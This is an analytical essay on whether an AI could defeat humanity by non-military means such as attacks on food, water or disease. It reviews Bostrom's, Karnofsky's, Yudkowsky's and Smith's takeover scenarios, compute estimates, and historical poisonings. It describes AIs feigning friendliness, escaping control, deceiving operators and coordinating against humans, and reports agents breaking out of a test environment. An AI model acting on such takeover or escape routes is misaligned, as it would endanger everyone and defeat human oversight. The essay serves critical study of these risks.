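# Whether an AI could defeat humanity without open war, and whether that ability would imply hostile intent

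## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked for decades whether a machine could overpower the people who built it. Some argue that a sufficiently capable AI could do so without open war, by attacking the food, clean water, public health and infrastructure that human societies depend on. They argue that such attacks would take fewer resources than fighting an army and would be harder for people to resist. This raises two questions: how easy such a defeat would be, and what anyone could infer about an AI's intentions from its ability to inflict one.

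The blogger Noah Smith, who writes mostly about economics, comes close to stating the view outright. In his early 2026 Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he ranked three ways of destroying humanity by difficulty. Hunting people down with an army of robots would be "fairly hard", starving them would be easier "but still a little bit hard", and killing them with engineered viruses "would not actually be very hard". He then asked whether his virus scenario was possible and answered that he did not know.

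### The argument, step by step

Smith's ranking is a conclusion, and he leaves several of the steps to it unstated. Spelled out, they look like this:

Premise 1: A sufficiently capable AI could obtain access to the tools, accounts, machines and people it needed.

Premise 2: With that access, cheap attacks that use no armed force (contamination, disease, the disabling of infrastructure) would be enough to defeat humanity.

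Premise 3: Humans could not respond in time to stop the attacks or recover from them.

Conclusion: Defeating humanity would be easy for such an AI.

Separate claim: Nothing in the premises or the conclusion shows that the AI would want to do it.

If an AI counts as "sufficiently capable" only when it can get whatever access it needs, Premise 1 is true by definition and gives no information about the systems that companies might actually build. The argument therefore needs a description of the AI that doesn't assume this access, and writers describe it very differently. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, imagines a "vastly more advanced life form" and thinks the task "ought to be easy" for it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that roughly human skills would suffice, given enough copies of the AI.

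All three premises must also hold for the same attack. If an attack is cheap and very destructive but slow, people have time to react and Premise 3 fails. If an attack is too fast for any response but does only local damage, Premise 2 fails. Smith's own doubts about starvation concern Premise 3. He expects many competing AI systems, so if one of them wrecked the software that runs farm machinery, people could probably use another to repair it.

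The word "easy" implies reliability as well as low cost. An attack that costs very little but almost always falls short of defeating humanity wouldn't make doing so easy, just as cheap tickets don't make it easy to win the lottery. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that cheap attacks would reliably do enough damage to defeat humanity, not just that they could do enormous damage. Evidence that a kind of attack is inexpensive supports only part of the premise.

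The separate claim is only that an AI's ability to defeat humanity does not imply that it would try to. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still consistently believe that AI systems will tend to attack people, provided that belief rests on other evidence.

### Defeat, disempowerment and extinction

Defeat means that humans are dead, subjugated or confined to the point where they can no longer resist. This definition is close to Karnofsky's, which covers a humanity "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" and explicitly excludes subtler harms such as manipulation.

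Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. It can happen without an attack. Sam Schechner's Wall Street Journal explainer, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, describes a worry about "enfeeblement", in which people gradually hand control to machines until they can no longer shape or even understand where they are heading. People in that position might still live long and comfortable lives.

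Extinction is the death of every human being, which is a much stricter outcome than defeat. A researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reported in Scientific American that his team had identified four capabilities an AI would need to wipe out humanity, and had concluded that an attempt lacking any of the four would fail. Even if that is right, an AI that lacked one of them might still leave only scattered survivors with no government, no industry and no means of striking back. Humanity would then have been defeated without going extinct, so the RAND finding doesn't show that defeat is hard. Similarly, proof that defeat is hard wouldn't rule out disempowerment, since people might give up control without a fight.

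People often fail to distinguish these outcomes in public discussion. "P(doom)" is a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

"Loss of control", the usual term in policy documents, has a similar problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of it in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, and proposed a scale instead. The scale, as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), grades cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A "deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss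 of control is severe but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and lasting. Only strict loss of control comes close to disempowerment, and only if it reaches humanity as a whole. A single AI running on servers that nobody can find would be out of control, but people might carry on much as before.

### Means, ability and intent

Non-kinetic means are ways of doing harm without explosives, projectiles or armed force. The term doesn't limit the number of deaths, which could be higher than in a war. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article by Ortutay and Chan published in the Los Angeles Times, opens with a scenario in which an AI sets off a nuclear war between states. The AI needs no army of its own, but the killing starts with missiles, so the means are kinetic and the scenario does not support Premise 2.

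Capability is what a system could do if it tried and had the necessary access. Access is everything through which it can act on the world: tools, accounts, laboratories, machines, and also people, since an AI with no hands might persuade or pay someone who has them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access, meaning resources and channels such as an internet connection, from permissions, meaning the actions a system is authorised to take. It compares a customer service chatbot with an AI that has access to cloud computing. The second has opportunities to copy itself that the chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. When a person is the one acting, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much an AI improves that person's success at a task compared with the tools they already had.

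Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as the study of how often, and why, AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues add that a loss of control requires both capability and a "propensity to use" it in ways that conflict with what people intend. None of this requires a view about whether machines have feelings. One can read "the AI would want to" in the separate claim as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that holds across many situations.

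Hostile intent is narrower than a harmful propensity. It means having harm to people as an aim in itself, rather than causing harm as a means or a side effect. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes how his pet rabbit bit his finger while trying to move a towel. The rabbit meant no harm, and the wound needed a plaster. Smith writes that he would be dead if the animal had been a tiger. The tiger could also have meant no harm, since the outcomes differ because of the strength of the animal's jaw.

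An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Money, computing power and continued operation are examples that help with many goals. An AI might deliberately harm people in pursuit of an instrumental goal without bearing them any malice, for instance to stop them from switching it off. Whether an AI "would want to" defeat humanity is therefore two questions, one about harmful propensities of any kind and one about hostile intent. An AI with no hostile intent could still have harmful propensities.

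### Three cases that writers run together

Smith's worry about starvation helps separate the cases. He says that farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and that AI will soon have written all of it. Suppose this software stops working across a whole continent.

In one version, an AI acts on its own and disables the machines in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, so the right question is what the AI wants. In another, a person who wants a famine directs an AI to cause it. The hostile intent is then human, and what matters about the AI is how much uplift it gives and whether it refuses. In a third, nobody intends harm, but the code contains a fault and too few people can still program well enough to fix it. Smith takes this possibility seriously because he thinks the skill could be scarce within ten years, as programmers who rely on AI get less practice.

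The harvest fails in every version, so evidence about how well a society copes with a failed harvest is relevant to all of them. Evidence about AI systems' goals matters mainly for the version where the AI acts alone.

Journalists mostly use two categories. Axios describes "two broad paths", in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Schechner sorts the fears into the same two groups. Ortutay and Chan report that many researchers see more danger in people, nations or groups using AI against their enemies than in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. These accounts tend to omit failures that nobody intended, or to count them as "loss of control" along with cases where machines resist their makers.

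Specialists divide these risks in still other ways. Bengio and colleagues put unreliable systems and loss of control under one heading, "malfunctions", which therefore covers both AIs that are merely faulty and AIs that act against their developers. They also note that somebody could deliberately build or instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or because they think human control is wrong. Uuk and colleagues study "unintentional" active loss of control, meaning that no human intended the outcome, although the AI may be seeking power systematically. They contrast it with passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Passive loss of control could end in disempowerment without any human or AI planning it.

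### How the question became public in September 2026

Specialists argued about these questions for years before most people heard of them. According to Alexander, the debate over how an AI could kill people began in the 2010s, when researchers imagined a single AI locked in a box it couldn't hack its way out of.

The debate reached the wider public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote on X that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, which gives the fullest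 text of the exchange that followed, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent, but added that current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon likewise told CNN that today's systems might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction.

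Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini's Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). She suggests several reasons why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete reason to be afraid. Many were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. And a senior colleague had publicly agreed with Coxon almost at once, when people might have expected a denial. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "esoteric debate" that had become a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people.

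They asked how it would happen. "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" wrote Axios on 9 September, and Schechner's explainer listed "How could that happen?" first among readers' questions. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked the same thing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. Forlini had a different complaint, calling the post vague because it gave no evidence of negligence at the companies and named no projects to shut down or laws to pass. Coxon could have supplied all of these without explaining how anyone would die.

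Coxon conceded on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Some critics take this difficulty as a sign that the claim is weak. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Walsh is irritated by the usual excuse that nobody can predict a superintelligence without being one, much as a dog can't imagine thermonuclear war.

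Alexander has a better reason for not naming a specific scenario. He imagines a man who doubts that the CIA could kill him and asks how they might do it. When told they could shoot him, the man says he'll wear a bulletproof vest, and the conversation turns to the merits of different vests. The general point, that a powerful organisation has many ways to kill one person, gets lost. This is a fair warning against fixing on any single scenario. But people accept the general point about the CIA because intelligence services have killed individuals before, by various methods. Nobody has ever defeated humanity, so the general point about AI has to rest on arguments about what greater intelligence, or greater numbers, would make possible.

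## Arguments that an AI could win without open war, and the objections

### Winning through greater intelligence

The best-known version of the argument from greater intelligence is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that people dominate other animals because human brains can do slightly more than theirs, so a machine with a similar advantage over people might come to dominate them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were very good at AI research, it could use that skill to give itself the others.

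Bostrom imagines the takeover in four stages. First, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. Second, the system takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow explosively. Third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It acts openly only in the fourth stage, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it. There is no war in the usual sense, because people don't know they have an opponent until it is ready to win.

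Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-plan and out-hack everyone else put together would very probably win, but this follows almost directly from the definition. Proponents need to defend the earlier step, in which a system that is merely good at AI research acquires superpowers before anyone else catches up or notices.

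Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more sweeping claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any working connection to the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. In his example, the AI invents a manufacturing technology far beyond anything people have, and people unwittingly help the AI get it started. He offers this as a lower bound, since a system much smarter than he is would presumably find something better.

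Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero as evidence that human ability is not an upper limit. The program surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas nobody can rehearse a new manufacturing process that way. Yudkowsky also stresses how hard it is for people to get a difficult technology right on the first critical try, and an AI that had to prepare its attack in secret would also get few tries. He answers that something much smarter than a person could learn from much less evidence. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. But AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of laboratory measurements. The disagreement is about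 how far thinking can replace experiment, and neither example settles it.

### Winning through numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't require superintelligence. In a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he advised anyone sceptical about superintelligence to "just forget about it" and assume that AI never becomes smarter than the most capable humans. AI would still be dangerous, in his view, because an AI, unlike a scientist, can be copied. His Cold Takes essay compares the copies to a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

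He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to create and run an AI that could do roughly the same intellectual work as a person. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the AI and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The division is simple:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

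The computation used to train the AI once could instead run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is equal to about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age (Karnofsky says "something like 5-10%") and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky in effect assumes that training takes about a year. If the same hardware finished training in three months, it could run four times as many copies at once. He treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

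The result is so large because Karnofsky's AI takes far more computation to train than to run. He assumes that it arrives around 2036 and notes that a later date would make the numbers larger. If human-level AI comes sooner, after a smaller training run, its makers will have fewer copies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's 10^30, although newer models may well have used more. If an AI trained with that much computation could do human-level work and needed as little computation to run as Karnofsky assumes, the same computation would support only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large company. However, training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030, if anyone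 could pay for it.

More recent estimates start from the hardware that companies already have. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's models process about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and divided that by the number needed to do a person's daily work. A person thinks the equivalent of perhaps 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's total equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needs far more tokens to do a day's programming, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million, with a very wide margin of error.

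Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) looked ahead to the end of 2027, assuming very fast AI progress. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post and so weaker evidence, estimated how many AI copies could run on the roughly 60 per cent of the world's AI chips that companies use to run models rather than train them.

| Estimate | Hardware | Number of copies or workers | What they can do |
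|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | What it took to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year | Anything a person could do remotely |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) | Only tasks that AI could already do |
| 01.me | The roughly 60% of the world's AI chips used for running models, early 2026 | 6.8 million | Computer work, with varying reliability |
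| Dean | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | Superintelligent research |

The two figures near 7 million agree only by coincidence, since one is for a single company and the other is for the whole world. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. When Epoch AI instead divided OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, 10^15 FLOP per second, it got only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's lower figure for the computing power each worker needs, the same division gives about a million. The number of "people" a data centre holds is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and perhaps by more than a factor of a hundred.

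Still, the figure of 300 million does not look absurd. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the company at 1.7 million by the end of 2025, which would raise the estimate to about 11 million workers. If capacity then tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on computing has been doing according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, the total would reach about 300 million by the end of 2028. It could grow faster if efficiency improves, since a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. But chip production could limit growth. 01.me calculates that half the world's capacity for advanced chip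 packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, would support only about 75 million workers at present efficiency.

The bigger gap is in what the copies can do. Epoch AI points out that today's systems fail at many human tasks however much computing power they get, so 7 million digital workers can't do the jobs of 7 million people. Karnofsky imagines copies that could do anything a person working remotely could. If the copies were better than people, far fewer might be enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a hypothetical "country" of 50 million geniuses, equal in number to about 1 per cent of the world's working-age population, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world".

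Even if the copies exist, Karnofsky still has to explain how they win, and his explanation involves much more than a cheap attack on the water supply. People could switch off the servers, so the copies need property where they are safe from shutdown, which they might get by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. They then make money and build up their strength. They might develop biological weapons, disable everyone else's equipment, or build robots and military hardware. He calls his account "necessarily speculative". It also starts from a large assumption, made for the sake of argument, that AIs all over the world coordinate against humanity.

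### Winning by stopping the farms

Noah Smith's starvation scenario requires much less. In 2023 he argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. In a 2026 Noahpinion post, he says he overlooked that they could also write code. He argues that once AI writes the software for farm and food machinery, it could stop the machines. People would begin to starve within a few weeks, and civilisation would fall soon afterwards. Smith notes that E. M. Forster told much the same story in "The Machine Stops" in 1909.

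To support his worry that people will lose the skill to repair the code, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who had help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about the library. He compares this loss of skill to the supply chains that failed during Covid because companies had cut out all the slack. The experiment gives his worry some support, but a quiz taken minutes after a lesson is weak evidence of whether anyone will be able to fix a harvester in ten years.

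The scenario has gaps even if the skills disappear. Writing a program does not give an AI control of every machine that runs it, so the attack would still need some form of continuing access. Smith draws a conclusion about "the entire human population" from a premise about farms in the developed world, but much of that population eats food grown with little or no software. Stopping a food factory would matter almost at once, but stopping a combine harvester would matter mainly at harvest time.

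Smith ranks starvation below engineered disease because he expects that people could call in a rival AI to repair the software, though he notes that the AIs might collude or the rogue one might lock people out of the others. He fears disease because Covid showed how vulnerable people are to new viruses. He doesn't spell out the contrast with farming, but it seems to be that a virus, once released, spreads without anyone controlling it, and no rival AI can reverse it by rewriting a program. His virus scenario begins with a human terrorist giving an AI its orders, so his main fear doesn't depend on an AI having hostile aims of its own.

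### Whether intelligence brings power

Toby Walsh, writing in CNA, objects that people who tell such stories confuse intelligence with power. He takes Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips. Walsh says it would need planning permission for its factories, interest groups would take it to court, and protesters would stand in front of the bulldozers, much as people now resist new data centres.

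This is a good objection to an AI that expands in the open, but a saboteur would act in secret, so it weakens Karnofsky's long build-up more than Smith's farm attack. It may be weak even against the build-up, because people have commercial reasons to do the building themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, despite the protests that Walsh describes.

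The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the comparison between species. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his complaint that Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a comparatively small increase in brain size, while ignoring the much larger increases earlier in evolution that brought no such power. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be to people as people are to mice, but Davis asks whether it might instead be as an elephant is to a mouse. One participant in the reading group made the related point that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today and far less power. On this view, most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and tools.

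Intelligence alone may not make a machine powerful. But AI systems start with much of humanity's written knowledge, and Epoch AI notes that millions of digital workers might pool whatever they learned on the job. They would still lack humanity's tools and the social standing that makes many of those tools effective. Money, for example, is powerful only while other people agree to honour it. When the reading group discussed an AI that gathers a large share of the world's wealth by trading stocks, one participant replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently before it let that happen.

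History offers some support for the view that an AI could win. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a few thousand Norman and allied troops won at Hastings in 1066 against an army drawn from a much larger kingdom, then reorganised its land, law and church so that power ran through their own people. A small force with better methods can gain lasting control over a bigger society. But the Normans had bodies and weapons, and they won by fighting a battle. They also took over a working country and kept its farmers farming, so the case is a precedent for subjugating a population, not for killing everyone. And because the example is chosen from successful conquests, it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

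Davis's objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky's argument, which makes no claim about what greater intelligence can do. But the argument has a similar weakness, because numbers aren't power either if every copy runs on a machine that someone else owns and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks a large population of them "would likely be able to find some way" around it. That may be right, but it is the least supported part of his argument, even though it most needs support.

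### Whether other AIs would protect people

Smith's reply about farm software is one case of a more general objection, that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, any one system that attacks people will meet resistance from all the others. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest. Even Dean, who expects computing power to become much more concentrated, predicts that the leading company will have about a fifth of the total at the end of 2027.

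Karnofsky calls the objection reasonable but thinks it fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to work together. The contest would then be between all the AIs and all the humans, regardless of which company owns which server. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he also describes a good outcome, in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals today. Both outcomes involve huge numbers of AIs, but they differ in how many are on humanity's side.

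So the objection depends on how many independent systems there are, and counting copies or companies is a poor way to measure that. If a thousand firms use the same model, they all share its faults, and a second copy may be no more likely to repair the damage than the first. Models from rival companies offer better protection, but they might also share a flaw if the companies trained them in similar ways. The objection is strongest against the farm scenario, where an independent AI could write replacement software and people would plainly see that they needed it. It does very little against Bostrom's argument, because the superpowers he describes exceed the abilities of everyone else combined, presumably including other AIs. A critic of that argument has to show that no system would ever get so far ahead.

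A balance of power also works better if people get some warning. Karnofsky expects warnings but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people stay out while the fight looks hopeless, then join very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He predicted in 2022 that scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble wouldn't make the world stop using them, and so far they haven't. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Epoch AI was testing how well newer OpenAI and Anthropic models did real work.

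### What defenders would gain

People could use AI as a tool to find faults in software, design vaccines and watch for signs of an attack, even without a loyal AI to fight the hostile one. An argument overstates the danger if it gives the attacker future abilities but leaves the defenders with present ones. In Smith's example of a terrorist in a world with automated virology, public health agencies would presumably have automated laboratories too.

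Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that large numbers of human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months, and might also help to show which systems were dangerous. Wiblin said the difficulty was that this meant asking "the agents that we don't trust to make themselves trustworthy". Karnofsky agreed that there was a lot to hate about the idea, but thought it could work.

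Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a defence must never fail, even as the number of possible attackers grows. He also argues in MIRI's essay that an AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system would itself be dangerous. That argument seems right for a single AI that guards the whole world, but it is less convincing for many modest defences, such as spare parts for tractors or better disease monitoring, none of which has to be able to conquer anything.

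How much AI helps defenders probably depends on what they have to deliver. A software repair can spread as quickly as the software attack did. A vaccine would take longer, because even if an AI designed one in an afternoon, people would still have to manufacture it and vaccinate billions. This gives some independent support to Smith's ranking, since AI would help defend against a farm shutdown more quickly than against a new disease.

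### Who would keep the machines running

An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply all of them. If it killed those people, or ruined the economy that employs them, it would soon stop working. Smith accepts this, and writes that an AI could safely do without people only if it controlled a fully automated chain of production, from mining and refining minerals to making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. He thinks AI will need people to act for it in the physical world "for years to come".

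Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give some idea of how many years this could take. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs and that demand rises sharply at the end of 2027. In that case, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly feasible, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Building the factories would take much of 2028. After that, the main shortage would be of precision gears for the joints, because each robot needs 20 to 40 of them.

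Billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million robots a year, making one billion would take a century. But an AI would only need to replace the workers who keep power stations, chip factories and mines running, not bakers or nurses, and nobody seems to have worked out how few that could be. Denain and Rivière also assume that human managers run the expansion, and they largely set aside robots that help to build more robots. Both assumptions would matter a great deal if an AI were in charge. Their figures are a guide to the next few years, but they can't rule anything out for the decades after that.

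There are three ways around the objection. Yudkowsky's AI invents a technology that makes human industry unnecessary, so his argument depends on that invention. Karnofsky's AIs wait while people build the robots and hand over the work because it is profitable, and they behave well until they no longer need anyone. Or an AI might subjugate people instead of killing them and keep them at their jobs, which would still count as defeat. But it would then rely on workers who could sabotage the power supply it needs to run, which would be a serious weakness.

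The claim that an AI could eventually defeat humanity is about a future in which machines do most of the work and perhaps control much of the military equipment. Karnofsky makes a reasonable case for it, provided that the AIs coordinate. An AI that won by having more workers and resources than humanity would first need someone to build the data centres, factories and robots, even if people paid for them willingly. The view under discussion, however, is that an AI could win easily and with few resources, by attacking food, water or health in an economy something like the present one. Smith's farm scenario is about that economy, and an AI that carried it out before robots could replace people would cut off its own supply of electricity and spare parts. Yudkowsky claims that victory would be easy, but he relies on a technology that nobody has built.

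However, the need for human labour only gives an AI a reason to delay an attack, and only if the AI has to keep running to get what it wants. It doesn't make food supplies or public health harder to attack. The terrorist in Smith's virus scenario wants to destroy the human race, presumably including himself, so he has no reason to wait until robots can replace human workers.

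## What past attacks on food and water achieved

People have long poisoned and starved one another, so there is some history for checking Premise 2, that cheap attacks without armed force would be enough to defeat humanity. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) searched news reports, court reports and older inventories for deliberate poisonings between 1946 and mid-2015 that were indiscriminate or affected more than four people. It found 224 attacks or threats against food and 84 against water.

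The food attacks caused 1,171 confirmed deaths. Only seven of the water incidents killed anyone, and five of those killed fewer than six people each. Of the other two, one killed 19 police recruits in the Philippines and one reportedly killed more than 200 people in Rhodesia. The total is roughly 1,400 deaths in nearly seventy years, or about twenty a year worldwide. Brainard and Hunter note that accidental poisonings affected many thousands more people over the same period.

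Few of the poisoners wanted to kill large numbers of people, so these totals are less reassuring than they look. Forty-nine of the food incidents were extortion attempts, which together caused one death. Cases in which someone had a large aim and some means of pursuing it are more informative.

### Small groups

Nakam (Hebrew for "revenge") was a group of about fifty Jewish Holocaust survivors. Its leader, the poet Abba Kovner, originally hoped to kill six million Germans. According to The Times of Israel's *Jewish avenger's sole regret*, the group first planned to poison Nuremberg's water supply, although some members had deep reservations about killing innocent people. Kovner came under suspicion while bringing the poison to Europe by sea. He threw it overboard, and police arrested him. His biographer thinks they probably suspected him of organising illegal migration. The plan therefore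 failed by luck, before it could be tested.

In April 1946 members of Nakam tried a smaller attack, poisoning bread meant for a camp near Nuremberg where the Americans held former SS men. They hoped to kill 12,000 of them. More than 2,200 prisoners fell ill, but none is known to have died. American investigators calculated that the poison they found at the bakery could have killed tens of thousands of people. Nobody knows for certain why it didn't. The plotters may have spread it too thinly in their hurry, or the prisoners may have noticed something wrong with the bread and stopped eating.

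The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had a much more modest aim. They lived on a 64,000-acre ranch in Oregon, and according to the Oregon History Project they wanted two seats on the county commission. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* says some of their leaders planned to make opponents too ill to vote in November 1984. In a trial run that September and October, they contaminated food at restaurants in the county's largest town. This made 751 people ill and killed nobody, which was consistent with their aim of keeping people at home on polling day. They failed because residents rallied against them for reasons other than the poisoning, and they withdrew their candidates and dropped the plan. Courts later convicted several leaders, and The Oregon Encyclopedia's *Rajneeshees* describes the commune as a ghost town by 1986.

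Health officials traced the outbreak without realising that it was an attack. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes how investigators compared customers who had fallen ill with customers who hadn't, narrowed the source to food served at ten restaurants, and ruled out a shared supplier or water supply. Nobody identified the culprits until a criminal investigation found a matching strain of bacteria in the commune's laboratory. That was months after the election, so the Rajneeshees could have gone ahead with the larger poisoning before then.

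Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money and people than either group, and its leader wanted to hasten the end of the world. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed no one. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

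Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous form of either organism it tried to use. Even if it had, he thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage, because its members lacked the practical skill that comes from working with living organisms. But he attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum kept trying, and its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These were airborne chemical attacks, so they are little guide to attacks on food or water, but they show that a group can fail for years and still go on to kill people.

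After Aum, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these predictions, about 25 years after the cult was active, no attack on that scale had taken place.

### Governments

Governments with far better laboratories have also developed biological weapons against agriculture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biowarfare Against Agriculture* reports that the United States produced and stockpiled diseases of wheat, rye and rice between 1951 and 1969, and that the Soviet Union ran a programme against agriculture from the 1960s to the early 1990s. National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the US Offensive Biological Weapons Program* notes that the American army replaced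 its biological agents every year because they didn't keep. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, records that the United States never used these weapons and eliminated them on Richard Nixon's orders in the early 1970s.

The two programmes suggest that military planners on both sides thought attacks on crops might work. They are poor evidence of how well such attacks would work, because neither country is confirmed to have used its crop diseases in a war.

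The attacks that governments did carry out had mixed results. In the First World War, German saboteurs infected more than 3,500 horses in the United States that were bound for the Allied armies. The Allies bought roughly a million American horses, so the loss made very little difference. Japan did much more harm in China during the Second World War. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* describes Japan's widespread use of plague, anthrax and other diseases against soldiers and civilians. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Japan also occupied much of China for years, but still didn't defeat it.

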